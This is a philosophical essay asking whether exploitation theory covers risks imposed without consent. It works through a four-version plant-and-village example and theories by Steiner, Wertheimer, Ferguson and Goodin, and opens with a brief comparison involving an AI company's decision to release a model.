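# Exploitation theory and risks imposed without consent

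## What is the puzzle about exploitation and imposed risk?

Exploitation, in moral philosophy, means taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit. Most of the theory concerns deals such as sweatshop jobs, overpriced rescues and drug trials in poor countries. Typically both sides agree to the deal and benefit from it, and the complaint is that one of them took too much. Risk imposition seems different because one party, the imposer, knowingly exposes other people to a chance of harm without their agreement. Often the people exposed get nothing in return. It is therefore not obvious that a theory developed for unfair deals applies to imposed risks.

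In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers decline. Häggström contrasts this driver with Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström estimates that Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives the decision might put at risk.

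Häggström lists two more differences. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger, with a very useful product to gain instead of five minutes and eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The missing permission does so regardless of the stakes, but larger stakes do so only if the possible loss grows faster than the possible benefit, since a bigger benefit alone is a reason to go ahead.

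The complaint about permission continues in Truthdig's September 2026 opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which accuses AI companies of acting unilaterally and "without the consent of the people". OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people, and also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

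Suppose the taxi driver had sped up without saying anything. Most people would call him reckless, and few would call it exploitation. A company that expects to earn a great deal from an activity that endangers strangers is harder to classify. It benefits from an activity that burdens them, which is at least the basic form of an exploitation complaint.

### Deals that are good for both sides and still unfair

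The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, substantially revised 2022) starts from the definition given above and then narrows it. A chess player who exploits a weakness in the opponent's defence does nothing wrong. Exploitation is morally wrong only if the advantage taken is unfair.

Exploitation can be transactional or structural. Transactional exploitation occurs in a particular dealing between identifiable parties, such as a factory owner and low-paid workers. Structural exploitation is built into the rules of a whole system. Karl Marx thought that the economic institutions of capitalism were exploitative in this way, and some feminists have argued the same about traditional marriage. The two can occur together, because a system may put people in a weak position that a particular employer then takes advantage of. A firm that endangers a particular village raises the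 transactional question first, since both parties are identifiable, but it is unclear whether anything between them counts as a transaction.

Exploitation can also be classified by its effect on the victim. Harmful exploitation, such as slavery, leaves her worse off than she was and than she was entitled to be. Mutually advantageous exploitation is an unfair deal that still leaves both parties better off than no deal. Philosophers have given most of their attention to the second kind because it is much harder to say what is wrong with a deal that the victim wanted and was right to want. If someone profits by harming or coercing another person, the harm or coercion already explains what is wrong. Alan Wertheimer, a political scientist whose work shaped much of the modern debate, called harmful and nonconsensual exploitation "a no-brainer" in a lecture for medical researchers, *Exploitation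 in Clinical Research* (2014).

The encyclopedia's standard example is a hiker lost in the desert. Someone offers her a bottle of water for $1,000, and she pays. The water is worth almost nothing to the seller, but it saves the hiker's life, which is worth far more to her than $1,000. Both have gained, yet the seller still seems to have taken unfair advantage of her.

The hiker's desperation cannot fully explain why the deal is exploitative. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation also deals with someone who has no real alternative, and nobody calls that surgeon an exploiter. The difference is the price, and we need something to compare the price with before we can say that the hiker did badly.

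Whether a person gains or loses from a deal depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare her position with. The hiker gains enormously compared with no sale at all, but compared with a sale at a fair price, she loses whatever she paid above that price. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that in a mutually advantageous deal the exploiter does not gain at the victim's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, measured against the fair-price baseline, the seller's extra profit equals the hiker's loss.

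The parties to an interaction divide the surplus, which is the total gain that the interaction creates. Suppose the owner of an old television would sell it for $50 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices. A sale at any price in that range creates a surplus of $50, and a price of $75 splits it equally.

Defining a fair deal as an equal split of the surplus gives the wrong answer in the hiker's case. If she values her life at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, of which the seller gets roughly $1,000 and she gets 99.9%. By the equal-split test, she would be exploiting him. Wertheimer proposed asking what price a competitive market would produce if neither side could use the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. That fits the hiker's case better, but it has difficulties too, and there is no generally accepted standard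 of fair price. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that philosophers cannot sustain the common view that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong.

### Before and after the outcome

Unlike the hiker in the desert example, who knows what she is buying, people who live with a risk do not know what they will get. We therefore have to choose whether to judge their position ex ante, by their prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what actually happens.

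An example from Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows how far apart the two judgements can be. Occasionally a part comes loose from an aeroplane in flight and severely injures someone on the ground. Endörfer supposes, for simplicity, that the passengers and the people under the flight paths are separate groups, so that one gets all the benefit and the other only the risk. Ten million people live under the paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury over a lifetime. Ex ante, the burden on each of them is tiny, no worse than many risks that people accept every day. Yet the expected number of injuries is ten, and at least one person will almost certainly be badly hurt. Ex post, that person's complaint is about the injury itself rather than a one-in-a-million chance of it.

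Endörfer writes about contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether the ex ante or the ex post standpoint counts. Before any accident happens, those who favour the ex post standpoint ask what outcome to expect and give full weight to the complaint of whoever will turn out to be the victim. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects to the usual summary that ex ante views look at prospects and ex post views look at outcomes, because a theory of risk has to guide people who do not yet know the outcome. The objection is fair for theories of permissible risk, but the plain sense of ex post, which refers to the actual outcome, is enough for describing how someone fared.

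### The plant case

In a simple example, a firm can gain 10 million from a plant that puts a nearby village at a small risk of death. The villagers get nothing from the plant itself, and together they would accept no less than 2 million to bear the risk. Running the plant therefore creates a surplus of 8 million compared with nobody building it. The example has four versions, which differ in what the firm does.

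In version 1 the firm asks for the village's consent and offers 2.1 million, which the village accepts because no better offer exists. In the other three versions the firm does not ask. It pays the village nothing in version 2, 2 million in version 3, and 6 million in version 4.

| Version | Does the firm ask? | Payment | Firm's net gain | Village's net gain, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
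| 2 | No | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 6 | 4 | 4 |

*Amounts in millions, compared with no plant.*

Version 1 closely resembles the lost hiker case. The village agreed, is a little better off than it would be without the plant, and gets just over 1% of the surplus. The hiker case shows why we shouldn't read too much into that percentage. But anyone who thinks a fair offer would have been well above 2.1 million can say, in the ordinary terms of unfair deals, that the firm exploits the village.

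The terms in version 4 are far better. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, a well-known standard for dividing a surplus, sets the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. If money is a good measure of how much each side gains, a payment of *p* million gives the village *p* − 2 and the firm 10 − *p*. The product (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*) peaks at *p* = 6, where it is 4 × 4 = 16. At 2.1 million it is only 0.79. The firm in version 4 therefore pays exactly the price that Nash's solution gives for two rational bargainers, but without any bargaining. Villagers who cared only about their prospects would much prefer version 4 to version 1, but the money would be its only appeal to those who cared about having a say.

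The firm's case also differs from the desert case in who creates the danger. The water seller did not cause the hiker's thirst, which would remain if the seller walked away. The firm creates the danger for which it then pays, or fails to pay, so the village would be safe if the firm walked away. Nash's solution does not capture this difference because it takes the starting positions as given, however the parties came to be in them.

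The standard categories cover only some of the versions. Wertheimer's lecture lists two types of exploitation, one harmful and nonconsensual, the other mutually advantageous and consensual. Version 2 would belong to the harmful type and version 1 to the advantageous type, if they are exploitation at all. Version 4 fits neither, because the village gains but was not asked. Version 3 is a borderline case, because the village is no better or worse off ex ante but still had no say. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* treats harm and consent as separate questions, which allows for an advantageous imposition without consent but does not settle whether such an imposition is unfair.

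The table also shows only the villagers' prospects before the outcome is known. A villager killed in an accident loses her life in both version 2 and version 4, and her share of the 6 million in version 4 does little to make up for that. If there is no accident, the village in version 2 has suffered no identifiable injury, and the village in version 4 is 6 million richer. Judged ex post, then, the payment matters less than the table suggests if there is an accident, and the risk may seem to matter less if there isn't.

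People could reasonably give any of three verdicts on versions 2 to 4. The first is that the firm exploits the village by taking advantage of people who are in no position to refuse and keeping a profit it has no right to make on those terms. This is most plausible for version 2 and least plausible for version 4, where the village gets half the surplus, and it conflicts with the common view that exploitation requires an exchange. The second is that the firm merely harms the villagers, or puts them in danger of harm, and that its profit adds nothing to the complaint. This is harder to defend for versions 3 and 4, where the village has lost nothing ex ante, so the harm would have to be the accident or living with the risk. The third is that the firm wrongs the villagers in some other way, perhaps by making a decision that was theirs to make, and would do so however much it paid. The verdict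 could also differ between versions. Someone might hold that the firm exploits the village in version 2 but wrongs it in version 4 only by not asking for its consent.

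## Why do most theories tie exploitation to an exchange?

In version 2 the firm puts the villagers' lives at risk and gives them nothing, so on the narrowest theories it does not exploit them. In *Exploitation Takes Time* (2010), the political philosopher Hillel Steiner defines a transaction as any event in which goods or services pass from at least one person to another. Gifts and robberies are both transactions in this sense, but Steiner counts neither as exploitation. For him exploitation is a kind of exchange, in which each side gives something and gets something back.

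Limiting exploitation to exchanges makes sense because it separates unfair terms from theft. A robber who takes a wallet pays nothing for it, so the victim has no unfair price to complain about. The wrong is theft, and calling it exploitation as well would add only that the robber profited, which is true of most robberies. An underpaid worker, by contrast, agreed to the job and is better off with it, but got less than she should have. If exploitation covered every profitable wrong, we would need another word for the wrong done to her. Ferguson draws a similar distinction. Some workers in what people call modern slavery never assented to anything, and he regards their situation simply as slavery, in which the employer steals their labour.

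Philosophers also concentrated on consensual, beneficial deals because they found them more puzzling, but this doesn't show that exploitation happens only in such deals. Even Wertheimer allowed for harmful, nonconsensual exploitation, and some accounts don't require an exchange at all. Only a definition like Steiner's rules out version 2 from the start.

### An earlier injustice and a low price

Steiner traces the unfairness of an exchange to an earlier injustice. One person exploits another when, because of that injustice, he gains more from their exchange and she gains less than they would have if the injustice had not occurred.

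Suppose two employers want the same labourer. One would pay up to $8 an hour and the other up to $5, so competition pushes her wage to just above $5. Then a gang illegally drives the lower bidder out of town. Her best alternative is now worth a little under $2 an hour, so the remaining employer can hire her for $2. She accepts and is slightly better off than she would be without the job, but the employer keeps about $3 an hour that competition would have forced it to pay her.

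In Steiner's theory, this employer exploits her even if it had nothing to do with the gang and doesn't know about it. *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* (Steiner 2017) argues that exploitation is a form of injustice and that people can therefore exploit others without intending to. But if she earns $2 because her skills fetch little on the market, or because many people are lawfully competing for the work, nobody exploits her, even though she is poor and the employer could pay more.

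Ferguson (2013), in *The paradox of exploitation*, objects that the theory has no condition about taking advantage, so it includes cases we would not ordinarily call exploitation. One might be an employer paying the going rate in good faith. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski worries instead that the theory leaves out some cases of exploitation. A hiker stranded in the desert through her own bad planning has suffered no injustice, but a rescuer who demands everything she owns still seems to exploit her.

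Steiner's defenders could reply that justice requires people to rescue the hiker, so threatening to leave her there is unjust. This reply is weaker the more she is to blame for her situation. They could also accept that a person who caused her own plight isn't exploited, arguing that people would take more risks if others always had to help them cheaply. But even someone who thinks the hiker should pay extra for her mistake may want a limit on how much.

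### The price in a competitive market

Wertheimer judges whether a price is fair by the conditions at the time of the deal, an idea that goes back to John Locke. Locke thought that a merchant could justly sell corn at a high price in Dunkirk during a famine, because that was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. That price depends on one captain's desperation, whereas scarcity raises the price of corn for every buyer.

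Wertheimer's hypothetical competitive market likewise leaves out a particular buyer's desperation. For the lost hiker, the fair price might be what water would cost if several well-stocked sellers were at the same spot. Wertheimer claimed only that such a price may well be non-exploitative, and allowed that it might still not be just, all things considered.

It is hard to decide which pressures the test should remove. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is nothing unfair about that. The higher price is easier to object to if she is hungry because a thief took her lunch. The test therefore seems to need a view about which disadvantages are unjust, and that brings it closer to Steiner's theory.

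Wertheimer's test is even harder to apply to version 1, where the village accepts 2.1 million. Suppose a single firm wants to build, and many similar villages would each accept the risk for 2 million. Competition among the villages would push the price down to about 2 million, which makes the firm's offer slightly generous. Now suppose only this village has a suitable site, and several identical firms want it. Their bids would rise to nearly 10 million, and 2.1 million would look like a very bad deal for the village. Both markets are competitive on one side, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them. A risk to the lives of people in a particular village also has no ordinary price to use for comparison, as water does outside the desert.

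### Pricing risk in clinical research

Research ethicists have dealt with this problem more directly, because people who join a drug trial agree to a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Ballantyne (2006) applied Wertheimer's principles for mutually advantageous deals to the charge that some pharmaceutical companies exploit trial participants in developing countries.

*'Relief of oppression'*, an article on what researchers owe to participants in the developing world, reports Wertheimer's view that we must judge a deal's fairness before the actual benefits arrive. The "fair benefits" approach also relies on agreement in advance. Sponsors and the community bargain over what participants should get, and riskier research calls for larger benefits, according to *Benefit sharing*. These benefits need not include the drug under study.

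On Ballantyne's "fair risk" account, participants should have an expected gain when they enrol, and the benefits should also be fairly distributed after the results are in. Suppose 100 people join a trial and each has a one-in-ten chance of a large benefit. Everyone's prospects may be good, but about 90 of them won't receive the benefit. That matters more when participants are risking their health and the sponsor is risking only money.

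Three principles express the idea. Circumstances should not force people to gamble to get or protect basic goods. If only one party is gambling with such goods, the arrangement should do as much as possible for whoever is worst off. A party that gambles for basic goods should have some guaranteed benefit besides the chance of a good result. Ballantyne applied these principles to a case of international HIV research and concluded that it benefited both sides but was still exploitative, because the participants' guaranteed benefit was too small to outweigh their risks.

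*More on Benchmarks of Fairness* (2012), a reply to Ballantyne, tests the account against four requirements for a standard of fairness. The account meets the requirement to look at the level of benefit and not its type. It has trouble with the other three: judging the particular deal instead of society at large, preventing discrimination based on need, and identifying one distribution as the best. It has trouble identifying a best distribution because "some guaranteed benefit" could mean a bus fare or a lifetime of medical care. It could also lead to discrimination based on need, because making very poor participants more expensive gives sponsors a reason to recruit people who are better off.

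The account also confuses the complaint that researchers take unfair advantage of participants in the deal itself with the complaint that they profit from an injustice that made the participants poor. Wertheimer insisted on keeping these complaints separate. *'Relief of oppression'* quotes him as writing that "justice relates to background situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions."

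For version 1, Ballantyne's approach would have us ask what the agreement provides for those who are hurt, even if everyone had good prospects on the day it was signed. A market price might not settle that question. The village's 2.1 million is guaranteed, but it would not make up for a death. The fair risk account's principle about one party gambling with basic goods could also describe version 2, but the account is about research participants, who enrol, whereas the villagers in version 2 have not joined anything.

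### The paradox of exploitation

Consensual and beneficial deals also create a logical problem that other cases don't. In the earlier television example, the owner would sell for $50 or more and the buyer would pay up to $100. Suppose the fair price is $75 and the owner asks for $90.

If deals are permissible only when they are fair, it is wrong to sell the television at $90. It is permissible to keep it, since people ordinarily have no duty to make a deal just because both sides would gain. A permissible act is morally better than a wrong one, so keeping the television is better than selling it for $90. But it also seems that a deal is better than no deal when both sides want it and it leaves nobody else worse off, which would make selling better than keeping. Each step is plausible, but the conclusions contradict each other. Ferguson calls this the paradox of exploitation.

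Version 1 has the same structure. The firm is free to build nothing, and if it builds, the village agrees and gains 0.1 million. Anyone who calls the offer unfair has to explain how making it could be worse than staying away. Version 2 creates no such puzzle because the village loses 2 million without agreeing to anything, so we can consistently say that the firm should have stayed away.

### What consent does to an unfair deal

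Ferguson's later argument about consent does not rely on the premises about benefit that produce the paradox. He accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, and argues that valid consent overrides it. On his view, if the worker's consent to a low wage is valid, the employer does not wrong her by paying it.

Ferguson first supports this with theories of rights. According to the will theory, holding a right means having the power to insist on it or waive it, so a worker with a right to fair terms could waive that right. According to the rival interest theory, rights protect their holders' interests, which might support a right to fair terms that she cannot waive, just as workers cannot waive a legal minimum wage. Ferguson replies that employers usually have no duty to hire her at all, and having no job would serve her interests even less than having an unfair one.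 If her interests don't give her a right to a job, he doubts that they can give her a right against an unfair job. An interest theorist could reply that a right might govern how people treat each other when they deal, even if neither has to deal.

Ferguson also appeals to everyday practice. He once considered selling an old smartwatch worth about $75 to his neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If his consent made it permissible for her to take the watch for free, and would have made a sale at $75 permissible too, it is odd to say that it could not do the same for a price in between. One reply uses Steiner's distinction between a person who sells cheaply as a favour and doesn't want more money, and an exploited seller, who would gladly take it. But then whether the buyer wrongs the seller depends on whether the seller would gladly have taken more, which the buyer may have no way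 of knowing.

All this applies only to valid consent. Fraud, coercion and pressure strong enough to disrupt a person's judgement can all make consent invalid. Ferguson defines coercion as getting someone to act by credibly threatening to do something wrong. He argues that unfair terms alone do not invalidate consent. His example is a tenured academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund a photography hobby. She understands the offer and doesn't need the money, so her consent is valid even though the pay is unfair.

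Ferguson concludes that wrongful exploitation requires invalid consent. In his view, the fraud or coercion is the main wrong, and it also "activates" the wrong of unfairness by removing the consent that would have overridden that wrong. He accepts that many standard examples of exploitation may therefore not be wrong, including sweatshop jobs that workers take with accurate information and without improper threats.

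On his view, the judgment of version 1 depends on what the firm will do if the village refuses, which can't be inferred from the price. Suppose the firm describes the risk accurately, gives the village time to decide, and will build nothing if the village refuses. It has no duty to build, so it threatens nothing wrong. The village's consent is valid, and the low price doesn't wrong it. Now suppose the firm offers the same 2.1 million but says that it will build even if the village refuses, in which case the village will get nothing. If it would be wrong to impose the risk without agreement, that offer is coercive, and the village's signature does not make the terms acceptable.

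### When the firm does not ask

In version 2 the village does not consent at all, so if unfairness is wrong unless valid consent overrides it, the unfairness here is wrong. The villagers can complain that the firm keeps 10 million while they bear a burden of 2 million, and the firm cannot answer that they accepted those terms. On this reasoning their complaint is stronger than the village's in version 1.

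This extends Ferguson's argument beyond the cases he wrote about. He restricts it to discrete transactions with an identifiable exploiter and victim, and he holds that the unfairness in exploitation is between the people who transact, while harm to third parties is a separate wrong. His example comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined fans happily paying to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. If Chamberlain's growing fortune gives him too much power over other people, they may have a complaint, but he has not wronged the fans who paid. The villagers in version 2 look more like those other people than like the fans, because the firm deals with its customers and suppliers, but the danger falls on the village.

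The extension therefore needs a reason to think a division can be unfair between parties who have made no deal. One possible reason is that the firm could have asked the village for permission. The village would have wanted at least 2 million, and the firm avoided paying it by going ahead without permission, so version 2 resembles version 1 with the price forced down to zero. But a robber could also have offered to buy the wallet, and we do not usually call a robbery a purchase at a price of zero. Someone who accepts Steiner's definition will say the firm has simply taken something.

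Even if the extension succeeds, unfairness would probably not be the main complaint. In Ferguson's account, unfairness is secondary to whatever made the consent invalid. The equivalent in version 2 is exposing people without asking them, and the one-sided division of the gains would make that wrong worse.

### A cheap deal after the risk is in place

Steiner's theory becomes more useful once the plant is running. Suppose the firm starts it up without asking, as in version 2. A year later, the firm offers the village 0.3 million for permission to continue and a promise not to sue. The plant will keep running whatever the village says, and a lawsuit would be slow and would probably fail, so the village accepts.

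This is an exchange, and both sides prefer it to no settlement. But before the plant existed, the village could have refused anything below 2 million and stayed safe. If the villagers had a right not to be exposed without their agreement, the firm violated that right, and the violation is why they now settle for so little. The firm gets their permission for at least 1.7 million less than it would have had to pay at the start, which is exploitation in Steiner's terms.

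People who had no part in building the plant could exploit the villagers too. Suppose house prices fall because of the danger, and a developer buys several houses cheaply just before the plant closes and prices recover. The developer profits from a price that the firm's injustice lowered, and on Steiner's view it need not have intended this. A family that buys one of the houses at the same price and lives with the risk for years is in a different position, because the house is worth less to them as well.

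The same goes for a shop that sells the villagers gas masks at the normal price. Zwolinski uses the similar example of a builder who charges the usual rate to rebuild a house after an arson attack to show that a person can gain from a past injustice without exploiting its victim. The example is a problem for a theory that condemns all such gains, but less of a problem for Steiner's theory if we apply his test to the price, which the arson did not change.

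Oddly, his theory implies that the firm is not an exploiter while it pays the village nothing, but becomes one by paying 0.3 million, which leaves the villagers better off than before the settlement. Steiner could reply that exploitation need not be the worst thing the firm does. It had already violated the villagers' rights, and it took advantage of that violation by buying their permission cheaply. This reply works only if the villagers had a right against the risk. If people may sometimes impose small risks on others without asking, and this was such a case, there was no earlier injustice for the firm to profit from, and Steiner's theory gives no reason to call the settlement exploitative.

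## Can people be exploited without agreeing to anything?

Enslaved people agree to nothing, yet almost everyone calls slavery exploitation. Ferguson (2020) calls it a paradigm case in *Are we all exploiters?*, although in his later argument about consent he classifies forced labour simply as slavery.

If slavery is exploitation, exploitation does not require consent. But this doesn't yet show that the firm exploits the villagers in version 2, where it endangers the village without asking or paying anyone. Unlike slaves, the villagers do no work for the firm and take no orders from it, so whether they are exploited depends on which feature of slavery makes it exploitation.

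### Labour or advantage

Marx explained exploitation in terms of labour. Part of a slave's work goes towards the slave's own upkeep and the master keeps the rest, although the slave seems to work entirely for the master. Some Marxists, and some liberals, therefore define exploitation as getting someone to do forced, surplus labour without giving an equivalent in return. On this definition, version 2 is not exploitation, because the villagers do no labour for the firm.

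The labour definition has trouble with other cases, though. The hiker who pays $1,000 for water does no work for the seller. Collins (2015), in *A Study of Exploitation for the Criminal Law*, discusses sexual exploitation, financial exploitation and the sale of human organs alongside labour exploitation. The definition may also cover too much. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation: A primer*, points out that a welfare state forces able-bodied taxpayers to give some of what they produce to people too ill or disabled to work. If forced, one-sided transfers of labour were enough for exploitation, the disabled poor would be exploiting the able-bodied rich, which hardly any Marxist would accept.

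Work may therefore be only one of the things an exploiter can take. *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* describes exploitation in its most general, neutral sense as extracting benefits from some source, and treats benefiting from other people's work as a more specific case. Suppose an enslaver hires out a woman to a doctor who wants to test a dangerous drug. She does no work that day, but the enslaver still exploits her, just as he does when he sends her to the fields. On both days, he takes advantage of someone who cannot refuse. If exploitation is understood this way, it could in principle include imposing a risk on someone.

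The enslaver, however, has to overcome the woman's will by force or threats, whereas the firm can ignore the villagers, who may not know about the danger. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes nonconsensual exploitation, which works against the victim's will through coercion or deception, from nonvolitional exploitation, which does not involve her will at all, as when someone sells photographs of her without her knowledge. Version 2 is closer to the photograph case than to slavery, so it needs a definition of exploitation that covers people who do nothing.

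### Using someone who is not cooperating

Under Feinberg's broad definition, one person exploits another when he gains by turning some characteristic of hers to his advantage, whether or not she consents or is harmed. In one of Feinberg's examples, a driver in dense fog follows the taillights of the car in front. He benefits from the other driver, who loses nothing and never agreed to guide him. Feinberg called this harmless parasitism. Nobody would blame the driver behind, so the definition needs a further condition to identify the wrongful cases.

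In version 2 the firm gains, and it arguably wrongs the villagers by endangering them without asking. It is harder to say which characteristic of the villagers it uses. The driver in the fog needs a car ahead of him, but the plant would run just as well beside an empty field, so the firm's gain may not come from the villagers at all. Perhaps the firm profits from their powerlessness, since it could not have built without paying them if they had a legal veto. If we count the lack of a veto as a characteristic, version 2 meets Feinberg's definition.

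The philosopher Allen Buchanan has a stricter definition, on which exploiting a person means using their capacities harmfully, merely as an instrument, for one's own advantage or ends. The firm acts for its own advantage, and it harms the villagers if a 2 million loss in their prospects counts as harm. Stephen Munzer's similar definition requires serious harm, which is harder to show if the plant closes after thirty years without an accident. Both definitions also require the exploiter to use the victim, so the empty field is a problem for them too.

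The encyclopedia's earlier edition calls Buchanan's idea of mere instrumental use unclear. He applied it even to two rich bankers doing business, each using the other for private gain. On one reading of Kant, we treat people as mere means only when we treat them in ways to which they could not possibly consent, such as coercion or fraud. The bankers could easily consent to their deal. The villagers could also consent to the plant, as they do in version 1, but it is hard to see how they could consent to the firm going ahead whether or not they consent. On this reading, whether the firm treats the villagers as mere means in version 2 therefore depends on whether we describe its act as running a plant or as running it without permission.

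It is also unclear what "harmfully" adds to Buchanan's definition. If treating people as mere instruments is itself a harm, the firm could exploit the village even in version 4, where it pays 6 million. If the harm must be something else, such as a loss of money or safety that the payment doesn't offset, version 4 probably falls outside the definition.

### Failing to protect the vulnerable

The political theorist Robert Goodin started by asking what makes the use of a person unfair. In Ferguson's reconstruction, Goodin rejects several obvious answers. If the unfairness were coercion, exploitation would be no different from theft. If it were the failure to give something back, accepting a gift would be exploitation. Using someone without her consent is not enough either. At an outdoor event, we might use a larger spectator's shadow to keep the sun out of our eyes without exploiting that person.

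Goodin concluded that to exploit a person is to play for advantage when doing so is inappropriate. He had in mind situations where our opponents have given up playing for advantage, are unable to play, or are no match for us, or where our advantage comes from their grave misfortune. He thought that in all these situations, however the weakness came about, the stronger party ought to protect the weaker one and does wrong by using the weakness for gain.

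Goodin's account has two main conditions: the exploiter must have a duty to protect the other person, and must gain by using her vulnerability. Version 2 easily meets the first. Goodin held that our responsibility for people grows with our power to affect their interests, and the firm has the power to kill the villagers. The villagers are also in the position of people who cannot play, because the firm never asks them. One could object that the firm isn't playing against them either, since it ignores them instead of trying to outmanoeuvre them. But it would be strange if a firm could escape the charge of exploitation by giving people even less of a say than they would have in an unfair negotiation.

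The condition about gain is more difficult, because someone can fail to protect people without using their vulnerability. Suppose the firm chooses between a rich town that would sue and a poor village that can't afford to, and picks the village for that reason. It clearly uses the village's weakness. Now suppose it picks the village because it needs a deep river, and would have built there whoever the neighbours were. The village's weakness still saves the firm at least 2 million, but it played no part in the plan. A defender of Goodin could say that the firm presses its advantage by keeping that money. That is plausible if the firm knows it is saving the money, but less so if it never thought about paying.

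*Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) criticises Goodin's account because it gives the stronger party a duty regardless of what caused the other's disadvantage. Such a duty could encourage carelessness, as with the badly prepared hiker. People might even take advantage of it, for instance by buying a cheap house beside a working plant and then demanding special protection. This is a serious problem for Goodin's general theory, but it doesn't affect version 2, because the villagers did nothing to bring the danger on themselves.

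### Benefits at someone else's expense

Hartsock and Roark (2019), in *Exploitation without Exchange*, argue that the exploiter and the exploited need not interact at all. Their example is a consumer who buys a shirt that someone made under near slave-like conditions. On their account, the consumer exploits the worker even if the two are far apart in space and time. This is because the consumer benefits, for example from a low price, at the worker's expense through how the shirt was made. The expense can include a loss of dignity as well as money.

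This account fits version 2 more easily than the others do. The firm gains 10 million from an activity that costs the village 2 million, and the account doesn't require any dealings between them. The firm's customers might be exploiters too. If the plant's products are cheaper because the firm paid the village nothing, customers share the benefit at the village's expense, much like the buyer of the shirt.

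Like Hartsock and Roark, *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019) argues that some people count as exploiters even though they never deal with their victims. It uses the idea of joint action to explain why these third parties share responsibility. That approach would probably distinguish the plant's investors, who make the project possible, from someone who buys one of its products in a distant shop.

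A critic might reply that the shirt worker at least made the shirt, while the villagers contributed nothing to the plant. *Who Exploits Who* (2006), which discusses the charge that a universal basic income would exploit people who work, suggests an answer. It describes a passive contribution as a sacrifice that benefits others and requires no action by the person who makes it. It argues that people who lose access to land because others use it commercially have contributed something, even if they never worked on it. The villagers could likewise say that they contribute their safety. The comparison is imperfect, because the new users of the land need what the others gave up, whereas the firm does not need the villagers to be less safe.

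Hartsock and Roark also need to explain what it means for a benefit to come at someone's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry describes a case from Jon Elster in which two equally well-off groups live side by side without trading. One group works hard because its puritan religion teaches it to despise its lazy neighbours, and it needs to see them to stay motivated. The neighbours work little because they wrongly think that long hours make the puritans so grim. The puritans would be worse off without their neighbours, and the neighbours would be better off without the puritans, but this doesn't seem to be exploitation.

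Elster's case seems to involve no mistreatment, since the puritans do nothing to their neighbours except live as they please. The shirt worker's conditions, by contrast, are wrong whether or not anyone buys the shirt. If that explains the difference, we can call the firm an exploiter only if exposing the villagers is wrong for some other reason.

### What the exploiter has to believe

Ferguson's two-factor account, from *Are we all exploiters?*, addresses a different problem. If every unfair transaction were wrongful exploitation, nearly everyone would be exploiting someone, and often we could not say whom to blame. For example, Ferguson usually takes the bus to work, and a return ticket costs, say, $5. The ride is worth more to him on some days than on others, but the price never changes, so on most days the gains are probably not divided fairly. Neither he nor the bus company can tell who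 is getting too much.

He therefore adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. Requiring an intention to gain unfairly would be too strict. A company might open a shop in a region for strategic reasons while foreseeing that it will pay its few employees unfair wages. We can blame the company for those wages even though they are a side effect. Requiring knowledge would also be too strict. Suppose a man believes that prices ending in odd numbers are unfair on Tuesdays, and on a Tuesday he sells an apple for $151. His reason is absurd, so his true belief that the sale is unfair isn't knowledge, but he is still to blame.

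In the final version of Ferguson's account, A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. He includes culpable unawareness because some slaveholders may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races but should have known better.

Suppose the firm in version 2 admits the danger and publishes an honest estimate of how many people might die. It cannot defend itself by saying that it never meant to endanger anyone, because a foreseen side effect is enough. But the firm can believe that the plant is dangerous without believing that the profits wrong the villagers. The managers might sincerely think that the plant's benefits to the country justify the risk and that nobody has a legitimate complaint. They might even think that exposing the villagers wrongs them, without thinking that the profit wrongs them further.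 Ferguson ties the required belief to the gains because it is supposed to give the exploiter a reason to take less, whereas a belief that the plant should not exist is a reason to close it.

The admission is better evidence of culpable unawareness. A firm that has published the risk knows that the villagers bear it, haven't agreed to it and are getting nothing. Unlike the bus passenger, its managers know who keeps the money and who bears the burden. If they have never considered that the village might object to their keeping the whole 10 million, they haven't thought carefully enough. Refusing to study the danger would not excuse them either, since Ferguson argues that most attempts to stay ignorant are negligent.

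The difficult case is a firm that has carefully considered the village's complaint and honestly rejected it. Ferguson imagines a slave owner who has doubts and looks into them but finds only propaganda that reinforces his false beliefs. Ferguson accepts that if the owner's ignorance is innocent, he does not exploit the people he owns, though he still wrongs them. Such slave owners must have been very rare. Innocent mistakes about imposed risk are probably more common, because thoughtful people still disagree about when it is permissible to endanger others without asking. The two-factor account could therefore clear many of those who impose risks of exploitation, though they may still have acted wrongly.

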